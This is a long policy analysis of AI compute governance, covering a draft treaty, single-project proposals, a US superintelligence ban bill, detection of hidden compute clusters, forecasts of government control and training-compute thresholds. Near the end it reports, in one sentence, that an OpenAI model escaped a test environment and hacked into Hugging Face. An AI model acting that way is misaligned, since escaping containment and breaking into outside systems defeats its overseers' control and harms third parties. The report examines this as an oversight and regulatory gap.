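Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100s in one data center. The site would probably count as "large" and stay where it is, although the draft doesn't specify a minimum size. The government would register the chips' type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would work on site, perhaps with tamper-proof cameras and power meters. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch them off. It would need permission to transfer any chips, with 14 days' notice, and broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

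The company could go on selling access to existing models and could build specialized systems, such as ones for medical diagnosis. Almost any serious training run, however, would need approval. If H100s run at 50% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 of them would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 17 minutes and the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. For a run between these thresholds, the company would have to hand over its training code and give supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The chips would still have a private owner and operator, but the two governments would jointly be the controlling authority.

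A university with 50 H100s in one building would be more than three times over the cluster limit. It couldn't comply by splitting them into four groups, because the draft treaty forbids breaking up clusters to avoid the rules. The chips would probably have to move to a larger data center run by someone else. The treaty could therefore remove many small operators, even though they would still own their chips.

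At the same assumed speed, the university's chips would take a little over two days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost eight months to reach 10^24. Its medical researchers could continue much as before, but the draft restricts their colleagues' research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, whatever the size of the cluster.

Governments might still end up owning some of the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could consolidate chips through eminent domain, or compulsory purchase.

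The draft can be lenient toward companies because it assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. In August 2025 it wasn't obvious that those models could speed up AI research very much, but the assumption now looks doubtful. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its own research. If running a model helps to build a stronger one, inspectors would have to check what each model is working on as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues expect such controls to be more invasive and don't know how difficult they would be. Governments that couldn't make them work might let far fewer companies run advanced models.

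### A single international project

The MIRI draft would allow nobody to train general-purpose frontier models. Other proposals would allow only one multinational project, and many of them use the model of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva jointly funded by its member states. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that a scientific laboratory is the wrong comparison because people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. It prefers the model of Intelsat, the international organization that built and owned the first global satellite communications network.

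Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a project with a monopoly on developing AGI, either by law or because nobody else could keep up. A small group of democracies would found it, and members would ban frontier training outside it. Votes would depend on each member's stake, with 52% going to the United States. The US would run the project day to day, while other countries would have a say in a small number of important decisions. Forethought considers this more feasible than giving every member a say in everything, and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

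This is a proposal rather than a forecast. It would formally replace several private operators with one multinational operator, but in practice that operator would be close to an American state-led project with foreign shareholders. The project might not own much hardware, since it could rent chips from Amazon or Google, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It might also be privatized later, as Intelsat was in 2001.

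China is the main difficulty, because a project of democracies would leave it free to run its own. The world could then have two frontier operators, and the monopoly would last only as long as the democracies' project stayed ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They want China in the agreement from the start, and they object to starting any project now because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. But they list a globally monitored development project among the conditions that might allow governments to lift the ban, so their plan could also end with one operator, perhaps decades later.

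### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A country could impose a ban without a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

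The definition of superintelligence became narrower between those dates. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered AGI. When the bill was introduced, the definition covered only AI that exceeds people across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

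The bill's list of six "precursor" traits could matter sooner. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and the first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as already able to automate such research. Read literally, the bill would make the leading developers' current models illegal. Casar has said it would not pause all AI systems, and companies with weaker models might be able to continue. The ban would affect the largest developers first, whereas licensing can favor large companies.

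The bill might also apply to companies that only own chips, because a cloud company that stores a banned model for a customer could arguably "possess" it. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a court or regulator could force a company to dissolve. If Google were dissolved, about a quarter of the world's AI compute would need a new owner.

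After the pause, companies would have to send the department their plans before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials would therefore be involved before training, whereas in the summer of 2026 they were involved only before release. The number of permitted developers would depend on how many plans the department accepted.

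The bill has not become law. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress but gave no probability. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill for the next Congress that would target AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might even attract some Republicans.

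A ban passed by Congress would bind only operators under American law. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. Roll Call reports that some critics, including people in the technology industry, don't want a compulsory pause without an international agreement.

### How much compute could stay hidden

An international agreement would still restrain only the operators that governments can find. The main objection to strict rules is that they might shut down the known frontier developers and leave secret ones in the lead. A hidden cluster wouldn't need to be large, because under MIRI's assumptions 1,000 H100s would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

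Sales records are a good starting point for finding hidden compute. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, use Epoch AI's ownership data, in which 4.5 million H100-equivalents belong to buyers in China or to smaller and unknown owners elsewhere. They think investigators could trace much of this compute too, leaving on the order of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

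A million H100-equivalents is a little less than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A single secret cluster of that size is hard to imagine, and many of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has listed. But the missing chips would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers sites that hold only 15% of the total.

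Satellites can find many of the larger sites by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A cluster of 1,000 needs only the kind of cooling equipment seen on a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters.

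Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, as data centers do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce at least that much. A government could therefore power a large hidden cluster without using the public grid. Chips also become about 1.6 times as efficient each year, so after three years the same power supply could run about four times as much compute.

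Inspections can confirm or rule out a suspected violation only if governments know where to send the inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining inspections with satellite images and documents from the suppliers of data center equipment, and using cameras to check that declared sites have no hidden rooms. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. The world has between 10,000 and 30,000 known data centers above 0.1 megawatts, so inspectors couldn't search them one by one.

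The draft also has a serious gap, because the United States or China could veto a surprise inspection of its own territory. Such an inspection needs the agreement of the whole executive council. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's spies and on whistleblowers, whom the draft would protect and offer asylum. These sources might expose a violation, but inspectors still couldn't enter the site without the suspected country's consent.

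A government that hides a cluster can defeat some of these methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that training on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is technically possible, but only in demanding conditions. A cluster in an old mine would be much easier to repair than one under the sea, and its builders could disguise the construction as mining. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

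At the speed MIRI assumes, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a training run of about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly 90 times MIRI's limit and about a fifth of the largest training run known in mid-2025. A cluster of 100,000 chips could complete a run about twice as large as that record in the same time.

The operator of a secret compute site would most likely be a state, since a state can close its airspace and hide construction. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities existed in 2025, but they expect governments to become more interested in building them. A treaty with weak verification could therefore shift frontier AI development from companies operating openly to secret state projects.

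A treaty would have a better chance of stopping new chips from reaching hidden sites. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, hidden clusters could not easily replace their chips, which usually last only a few years. But better training methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, after three years a hidden cluster could train models that would once have needed about 27 times as much compute. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware.

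Waiting would make untraced chips harder to find. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold in a year and the untraced share stays the same, the untraced amount would rise from 1 million to 2.6 million H100-equivalents.

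## Why probability estimates of government control disagree

In early June 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier development before 2029. Estimates for other kinds of government control are usually higher, but they range from 10% to 78% and are hard to compare. Some are about a government takeover of a company, some about a government-led project, and some about rules that would leave companies and projects in private hands. The deadlines also differ, and most of the estimates predate June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

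### The IAPS workshop

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, produced the most detailed estimate at a three-hour online workshop in 2025. In *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe how eleven participants forecast who would build the first "AIR-10" system, meaning an AI that would let a leading research team develop better algorithms and model designs ten times as fast.

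Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build AIR-10, assuming that someone in the United States would build it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model, so that it could choose how to use it.

The organizers invited 26 people from a list of 82, and 11 came: six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and two major AI companies. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each participant first made an estimate alone and wrote down the reasons. They then read one another's estimates under pseudonyms, looked at historical data and discussed their disagreements with a facilitator. The protocol doesn't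 require a consensus, so everyone gave their own final estimate and the organizers took the average.

The average estimate was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, these ranges ran from 11% to 61%. The workshop didn't narrow the ranges or change many minds, since participants' first estimates explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones.

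The 34% applies only if AIR-10 arrives in the United States by 2035. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of that should put the chance of both things happening at about 20%.

Participants divided the 34% among five routes:

| Route | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government wouldn't have to pick a winner | Rivals may work together badly |
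| Contract with one private company | 9% | The company would get funding and some legal protection | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory from start to finish | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Its laboratories are far behind in compute and talent |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for fast action | Officials may not recognize the crucial training run until it is over |
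| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival could pull ahead | Companies already want to build AIR-10 |

Consortia, contracts and legal compulsion account for 26 of the 34 percentage points, and in all three cases companies could do the work on chips they own or rent. Only the other 8 points are for outcomes in which a government laboratory must finish the work. The 34% is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the state would own.

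The most common argument for a government-led project was the threat from China. Against this, four participants thought the government would rather support private developers than replace them, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan. Three expected the government to acquire the system only after a company had built it, which would not count as a government-led project. One thought faster AI research might not alarm officials the way a weapon would.

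The events of June 2026 only slightly weaken the argument that the government moves slowly. The Commerce Department acted within days of Fable 5's launch, but sending a letter to stop people using a model is much easier than organizing a project to build one.

If the government led the project, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it, rather than a civilian body such as the Energy Department. Multiplying the two averages gives about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control, again assuming that AIR-10 arrives in the United States by 2035.

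### Base rates from history

Anderson-Samways and Delaney sorted 35 past American innovations into five reference classes, groups of cases that resemble AIR-10 in some way, and calculated how often the government had led the project in each. The share was 23% for AI developments, 40% for general-purpose technologies, 57% for technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 63% for ambitious scientific and engineering projects, and 78% for megaprojects, which cost more than 0.1% of GDP.

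AIR-10 arguably belongs in all five classes, so two forecasters could agree on every fact about AI and still start 55 points apart. One who sees AIR-10 as another step in the history of AI would start from 23%, and one who thinks mainly of its cost would start from 78%.

The highest figure looks too high and the least relevant today. Megaprojects tend to be government-led because governments have more money than any company, but the threshold of 0.1% of American GDP is now about $30 billion. A single company would exceed that in under a year at the rate Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The 23% estimate looks too low, because few past AI systems mattered as much to national security as AIR-10 would.

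Participants also had a tool for weighting the classes. With equal weights, it gives a 59% chance of government leadership for AIR-10, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. This differs from the plain average of the five percentages, 52%, because the tool uses a regression to estimate how each feature affects the chance of government leadership, then applies the result to AIR-10. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but the group's final estimate was still 25 points below the tool's. One participant noted that the government has led fewer such projects since the Cold War.

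A research fellow made a separate count of important technologies invented between 1880 and 2023. The US government controlled the equivalent of 7.7 out of 27.5, or 28%, where control means making at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The fractions come from inventions with several developers, such as the digital computer, which counts as a third of a government-controlled technology. The 28% matches the workshop forecasters' average but doesn't independently support it, since the fellow used an earlier dataset by Anderson-Samways.

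The government controlled 35% of the technologies from the world wars and the Cold War, and 19% of those from peacetime. These samples are very small. One more government-controlled invention among the 12 from peacetime would raise that rate from 19% to 28%, and deciding who controlled an invention is partly a matter of judgment. There is a similar gap by cost, with the government controlling 38% of the technologies that would cost billions of dollars at today's GDP and 24% of cheaper ones.

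The fellow also combined the wartime and peacetime rates with forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The resulting estimate is about 30% if there are ten years of cold war with China, and about 20% if there are ten years of peace. On these figures, relations with China affect the estimate much less than the choice of reference class does.

### Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi

Metaculus combines probabilities that its members submit, without any betting. Its question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20% with 82 forecasters in autumn 2025, and had risen to 23% with 111 forecasters by early June 2026. Members thought a legal power to block releases less likely. The estimate for *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) stayed at 10% as the number of forecasters grew from 18 to 72. An older and broader Metaculus question, *Will the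 research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, concerns whether that group will be part of a nationalized organization in any country.

Kalshi is a real-money prediction market, where the price of a contract works as a probability. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026) gives Kalshi's price as 37% on March 18, 2026. According to Octagon AI, it had reached 40% by early June, but people had traded only 419 contracts, which would cost about $170 at that price. The price is weak evidence of what informed people believe, because so few contracts were traded and because it fell nine points on April 16 and recovered two days later for no obvious reason.

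People on Manifold bet play money. The market *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* had 88 traders in February 2026, but Manifold's other markets on the subject are much smaller. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* and *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* had nine traders each, and *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* had four.

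| Event | Deadline | Estimate | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led US project builds the first AIR-10, if the US builds it in time | End of 2035 | 34% | 2025 | Anderson-Samways and Delaney |
| A nationalized organization builds the first AGI | None given | 12% | End of 2024 | Metaculus |
| US has a formal veto over frontier deployment | End of 2027 | 10% | Second half of 2025 | Metaculus |
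| US takes control of any American AI company or project | End of 2028 | 23% | Early June 2026 | Metaculus |
| US takes operational control of any private AI company or project | End of 2029 | 40% | Early June 2026 | Kalshi, via Octagon AI |
| US functionally seizes control of Anthropic | End of 2027 | 14% | April 2026 | Manifold |
| US owns or controls a major AI laboratory | End of 2028 | 23% | September 2025 | Manifold |
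| US controls OpenAI or its major technologies | End of 2029 | 21% | February 2026 | Manifold |
| "Hard nationalization" of any frontier company | End of 2029 | 47% | September 2025 | Manifold |
| "Soft nationalization" of any frontier company | End of 2029 | 78% | September 2025 | Manifold |

### Which definitions the June 2026 withdrawal meets

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a good test of these definitions because it was a drastic use of state power that did not change who owned or managed Anthropic.

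It clearly fails the IAPS definition, because Commerce didn't decide when Anthropic trained the models and didn't acquire them. Anderson-Samways and Delaney even exclude a case in which the president gets daily reports on a training run and can stop it, but lets the company finish and deploy the model. They also exclude a law that only requires companies to give the government a copy of certain models. The two together could count, even if the company did all the work on its own chips.

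The Kalshi rule of "operational control" almost certainly excludes the withdrawal too, because Anthropic went on managing itself.

Manifold's market on a seizure of Anthropic comes closer to covering Commerce's action. Its rules include a government power to override the company's leadership on model deployment, which is roughly the power Commerce used. But they exclude oversight limited to regulatory compliance, and Commerce acted through an export license requirement, so the withdrawal probably doesn't count.

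Under its rules, the OpenAI market can resolve to "yes" if credible reports show that the government consistently directs the chief executive's major decisions or successfully pressures the company over them. OpenAI's agreement to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 fits that description except for the word "consistently". A few more episodes like it could resolve the market to "yes" without any takeover.

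"Soft nationalization" comes closest to being met. Under Manifold's rules, the government must meet at least one condition in two of three categories: management, operations and finance. One operational condition is approval of all foreign customers, and Commerce's license requirement amounted to that for 18 days. On a literal reading, the withdrawal met half of the definition. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement.

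To meet the other half, the government could put permanent liaisons with broad oversight inside a company, appoint two voting board members or require a share of the profits. An ordinary shareholding might not be enough. Trump has pointed to the government's stake in Intel as a possible model for AI companies, but CoinGape notes that this stake is 9.9% of the stock with no board seat. Manifold's rules require more than 25% of the votes, or special shares with a veto over major decisions.

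The result of the Metaculus question on a veto depends on the word "formal". The license requirement was legally binding, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), but it applied to exports and certain transfers, not to releases in general. Someone who agrees with the Center for American Progress that the government already licenses models in practice could still think a formal veto before 2028 unlikely.

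Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) stood at 35% in mid-June, just after the withdrawal. A "yes" resolution requires a new law or a final binding rule specifically for the most capable models, so a letter to one company or a voluntary framework would not count.

Kalash defines nationalization much more broadly, to include subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts. He concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun, which makes its probability 100% under that definition.

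Deadlines can matter as much as wording. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) gave a 1.9% chance that the government would limit foreign access to some generative AI services before 2026. The order to Anthropic imposed a very similar limit less than six months after that deadline. The forecast may have been reasonable for the few weeks remaining, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as the chance that the policy would ever be adopted.

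### Definitions, deadlines and beliefs

Manifold's two estimates for nationalization show roughly how much definitions matter. On the same day and with the same deadline, the same market gave soft nationalization a 78% chance and hard nationalization 47%, a difference of 31 points. The IAPS experts and forecasters, however, shared one definition and saw the same data, so the 12-point gap between their estimates reflects a difference in belief.

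Definitions can even reverse the order of two forecasts. IAPS participants put the probability of a government role at 34%, compared with 12% on Metaculus, but the Metaculus figure is for a nationalized organization. The nearest IAPS routes, a government laboratory and nationalization, add up to only 8%. A Manifold question from February 2025 also excludes relationships like those between the government and military contractors. Without the contractor route, the IAPS estimate falls to 25%.

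Kalshi's later deadline explains part of the remaining gap. Both estimates date from early June 2026, but Kalshi's 40% covers the period to the end of 2029 and Metaculus' 23% only to the end of 2028. If the monthly risk implied by the Metaculus figure stayed constant through 2029, the probability would rise to about 30%. The other ten percentage points could come from the questions' wording, different beliefs or the tiny volume of trading on Kalshi.

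Beliefs also change over time. Manifold's estimate for OpenAI fell from 37% in November 2024 to 21% in February 2026, although the market's title and deadline stayed the same. If the monthly risk had stayed constant, the shorter time remaining would have lowered the estimate only to about 30%, so traders probably also became more skeptical.

Forecasts can differ a lot even when they use the same labels. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* put the probability of soft nationalization for OpenAI at 25%, about half of Manifold's 49% a month earlier. But only two people had made forecasts on the Metaculus question, so the difference may be little more than chance.

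### What would move the estimates

Because the definitions differ, the same event can settle one estimate and hardly change another. For example, a law that let Commerce refuse to approve a release would settle the question about a formal veto but barely affect the IAPS estimate.

| Estimate | Should rise if | Should fall if |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led AIR-10 project | Congress funds a consortium, or a contract gives officials control over a training run and its result | A company comes close to AIR-10 without such an arrangement |
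| Control of a company or project | Officials start to replace a developer's managers | A court rules that the president needs a new law to do so |
| Formal veto | An agency proposes a binding rule on releases | The secret framework turns out to let developers refuse without consequences |
| Soft nationalization | The government gets board seats or a share of profits and reimposes license requirements | Courts rule that using a model remotely is not an export |
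| Hard nationalization | A leading developer fails and the government offers to buy it | Developers keep raising private capital easily |
| Historical base rates | A cold war with China makes the wartime cases a better comparison | Companies keep paying for projects that once needed public money |

Estimates can also change without any government action. Manifold's price history for the OpenAI market links a 15-point rise to the publication of Aschenbrenner's essays in 2024.

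## How the threshold for control changes the number of operators

The number of AI compute operators depends on how large an organization must be to count as one. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If every cluster above the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents counted, these could in principle belong to more than a million operators. If only organizations using over 5% of the world's compute counted, there would be fewer than 20. Three of the five leading American developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) would have qualified, and Meta would have been borderline.

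Most proposed rules set the threshold in one of two ways. A training threshold applies to the total FLOP of a training run, while a cluster threshold applies to the chips, whatever they are used for. A cloud company that owns 100,000 chips and only rents them out is far above any proposed cluster threshold, but it never crosses a training threshold.

A patient operator can also cross a training threshold on a small cluster. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s, roughly the limit in the Commerce Department's rule on remote access, would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and 500 years to reach 10^26, so a very low threshold on cluster size also limits training.

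### How many runs the world's chips could hold

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Dividing a threshold by this number gives the number of chips needed to reach it in a 90-day run. Dividing a world stock of 20 million chips by the number needed per run gives the maximum number of runs that could take place at once.

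| Training threshold | H100s needed for 90 days | Most runs at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 62,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 6,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 620 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 62 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3.2 million | 6 |

These figures depend on the assumed speed. At the faster speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a 10^26 run would need only about 13,000 H100s, and the ceiling would rise to about 1,600 runs.

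There are far fewer operators than possible runs. The five leading developers had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for 190 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Much of the world's compute is also in use for other work or in clusters too small for a run of this size.

The threshold also affects how many operators are states. The table below applies the same arithmetic to OpenAI's site in Abilene and four government-backed systems.

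| System | FLOP in 90 days | Passes 10^25? | Passes 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, December 2025 | 7.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| JUPITER, Germany | 7.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | 3.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Cluster used for South Korea's A.X K1 | 4.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Adastra2, France | 3.4 × 10^23 | No | No |

JUPITER would need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and its scientific users would have to give up the whole machine for that time. Almost all the operators covered by a threshold of 10^26 are therefore companies. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 adds some public machines, but it would probably add many more private operators.

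### Kumar and Manning's forecast

The EU's AI Act imposes extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Biden administration's diffusion rule used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) provides the most detailed forecast of how many models will cross these thresholds. Kumar and Manning wanted to know how much work regulators were taking on.

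They started with the total compute used for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of Dean's forecast of 3.4-fold and a historical rate of 6.3-fold, with Dean's forecast given three times the weight. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, when the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, models within a factor of ten of that size accounted for about 90% of training compute. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest run each year would use between 5% and 50% of the total. Their program drew models at random from each size range until it had used up the available compute, and repeated this 1,000 times.

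| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | New models within tenfold of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The columns for fixed thresholds are running totals, while the last column counts only the models released that year. The number of new models above a fixed threshold grows each year, but the number above a threshold that moves with the largest run stays at about 15 a year.

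When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, their intervals contained every count they checked. But some of these intervals were very wide, and the method uses only a few years of data. Its database of notable models also leaves out many smaller ones, so the medians are probably too low.

A steady number of operators is convenient for regulators, but a threshold that moves with the largest training run can exempt a model that has become no safer. Suppose the rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is covered. If another company then completes a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the smaller model is no longer covered. Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

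### Why models are not operators

One developer can release many models. The median forecast of 15 models within a factor of ten of the largest would mean five frontier developers if each released three such models a year, or 15 if each released one. The running totals also include models that their developers may have withdrawn.

Publishing a model's weights increases the number of operators, since thousands of organizations can then run the same model. Kumar and Manning point out that companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties under the EU's rules. Those rules would not cover a model available only in China.

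The forecast assumes that the number of frontier developers will grow. If the largest run takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can train a model that large, while as many as 20 can if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to reach the frontier, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals, and adjusted the likely size of the largest run accordingly. Their results therefore can't be used as evidence that the number of frontier developers will grow.

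### Rising efficiency

A fixed training threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to get more out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, compared with the earlier estimate of threefold.

One study combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. It expressed a model's score on that scale as C = k log F + b, where F is the model's training compute and b measures the quality of its training methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore raised scores each year by as much as multiplying training compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

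The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year. It depends on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Two families imply four- and fivefold improvements a year. The third implies 20-fold, a result Ho and colleagues are suspicious of. The method also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs.

A fixed threshold would quickly become less effective, even at the lower estimates. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP today takes 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. If the compute needed to match that model fell sixfold a year, a 90-day run would take about 5,400 H100s after one year, 900 after two and 150 after three. If it fell threefold a year, the run would take about 1,200 after three years. If the world's chip stock also grew 2.6-fold a year, then at the sixfold rate the maximum number of simultaneous runs at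 this level of ability would rise from 620 to about 9,700 in one year.

A regulator would have to lower the threshold at the same rate to keep catching models of the same ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that treaty inspectors must either monitor a large amount of compute from the start or keep increasing the amount they monitor.

### Kaplan's disclosure

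The best evidence on this problem is the training record that Anthropic's chief science officer published on December 4, 2026, in response to an OpenAI proposal for pacing AI development (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Early in 2025, Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted by Willison).

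IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said some of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs had advanced the frontier. McCandlish also said that because the rules relied on this threshold, they did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that an OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face.

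Anthropic used to support a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point for regulation, but since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. However, if progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of it.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers had assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more compute. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could cut this to about 10^26. If so, a hidden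 cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilization would still need more than nine months to match Fable 5. One more year of sixfold progress would cut that to seven weeks.

### Who would escape a fixed rule

California's frontier AI law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A single model above the threshold brings a developer under the law. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a new model applies only to models above the threshold, so most of Anthropic's 2026 releases would apparently have been exempt from it. A more efficient developer that never crossed 10^26 FLOP would be exempt from the entire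 law.

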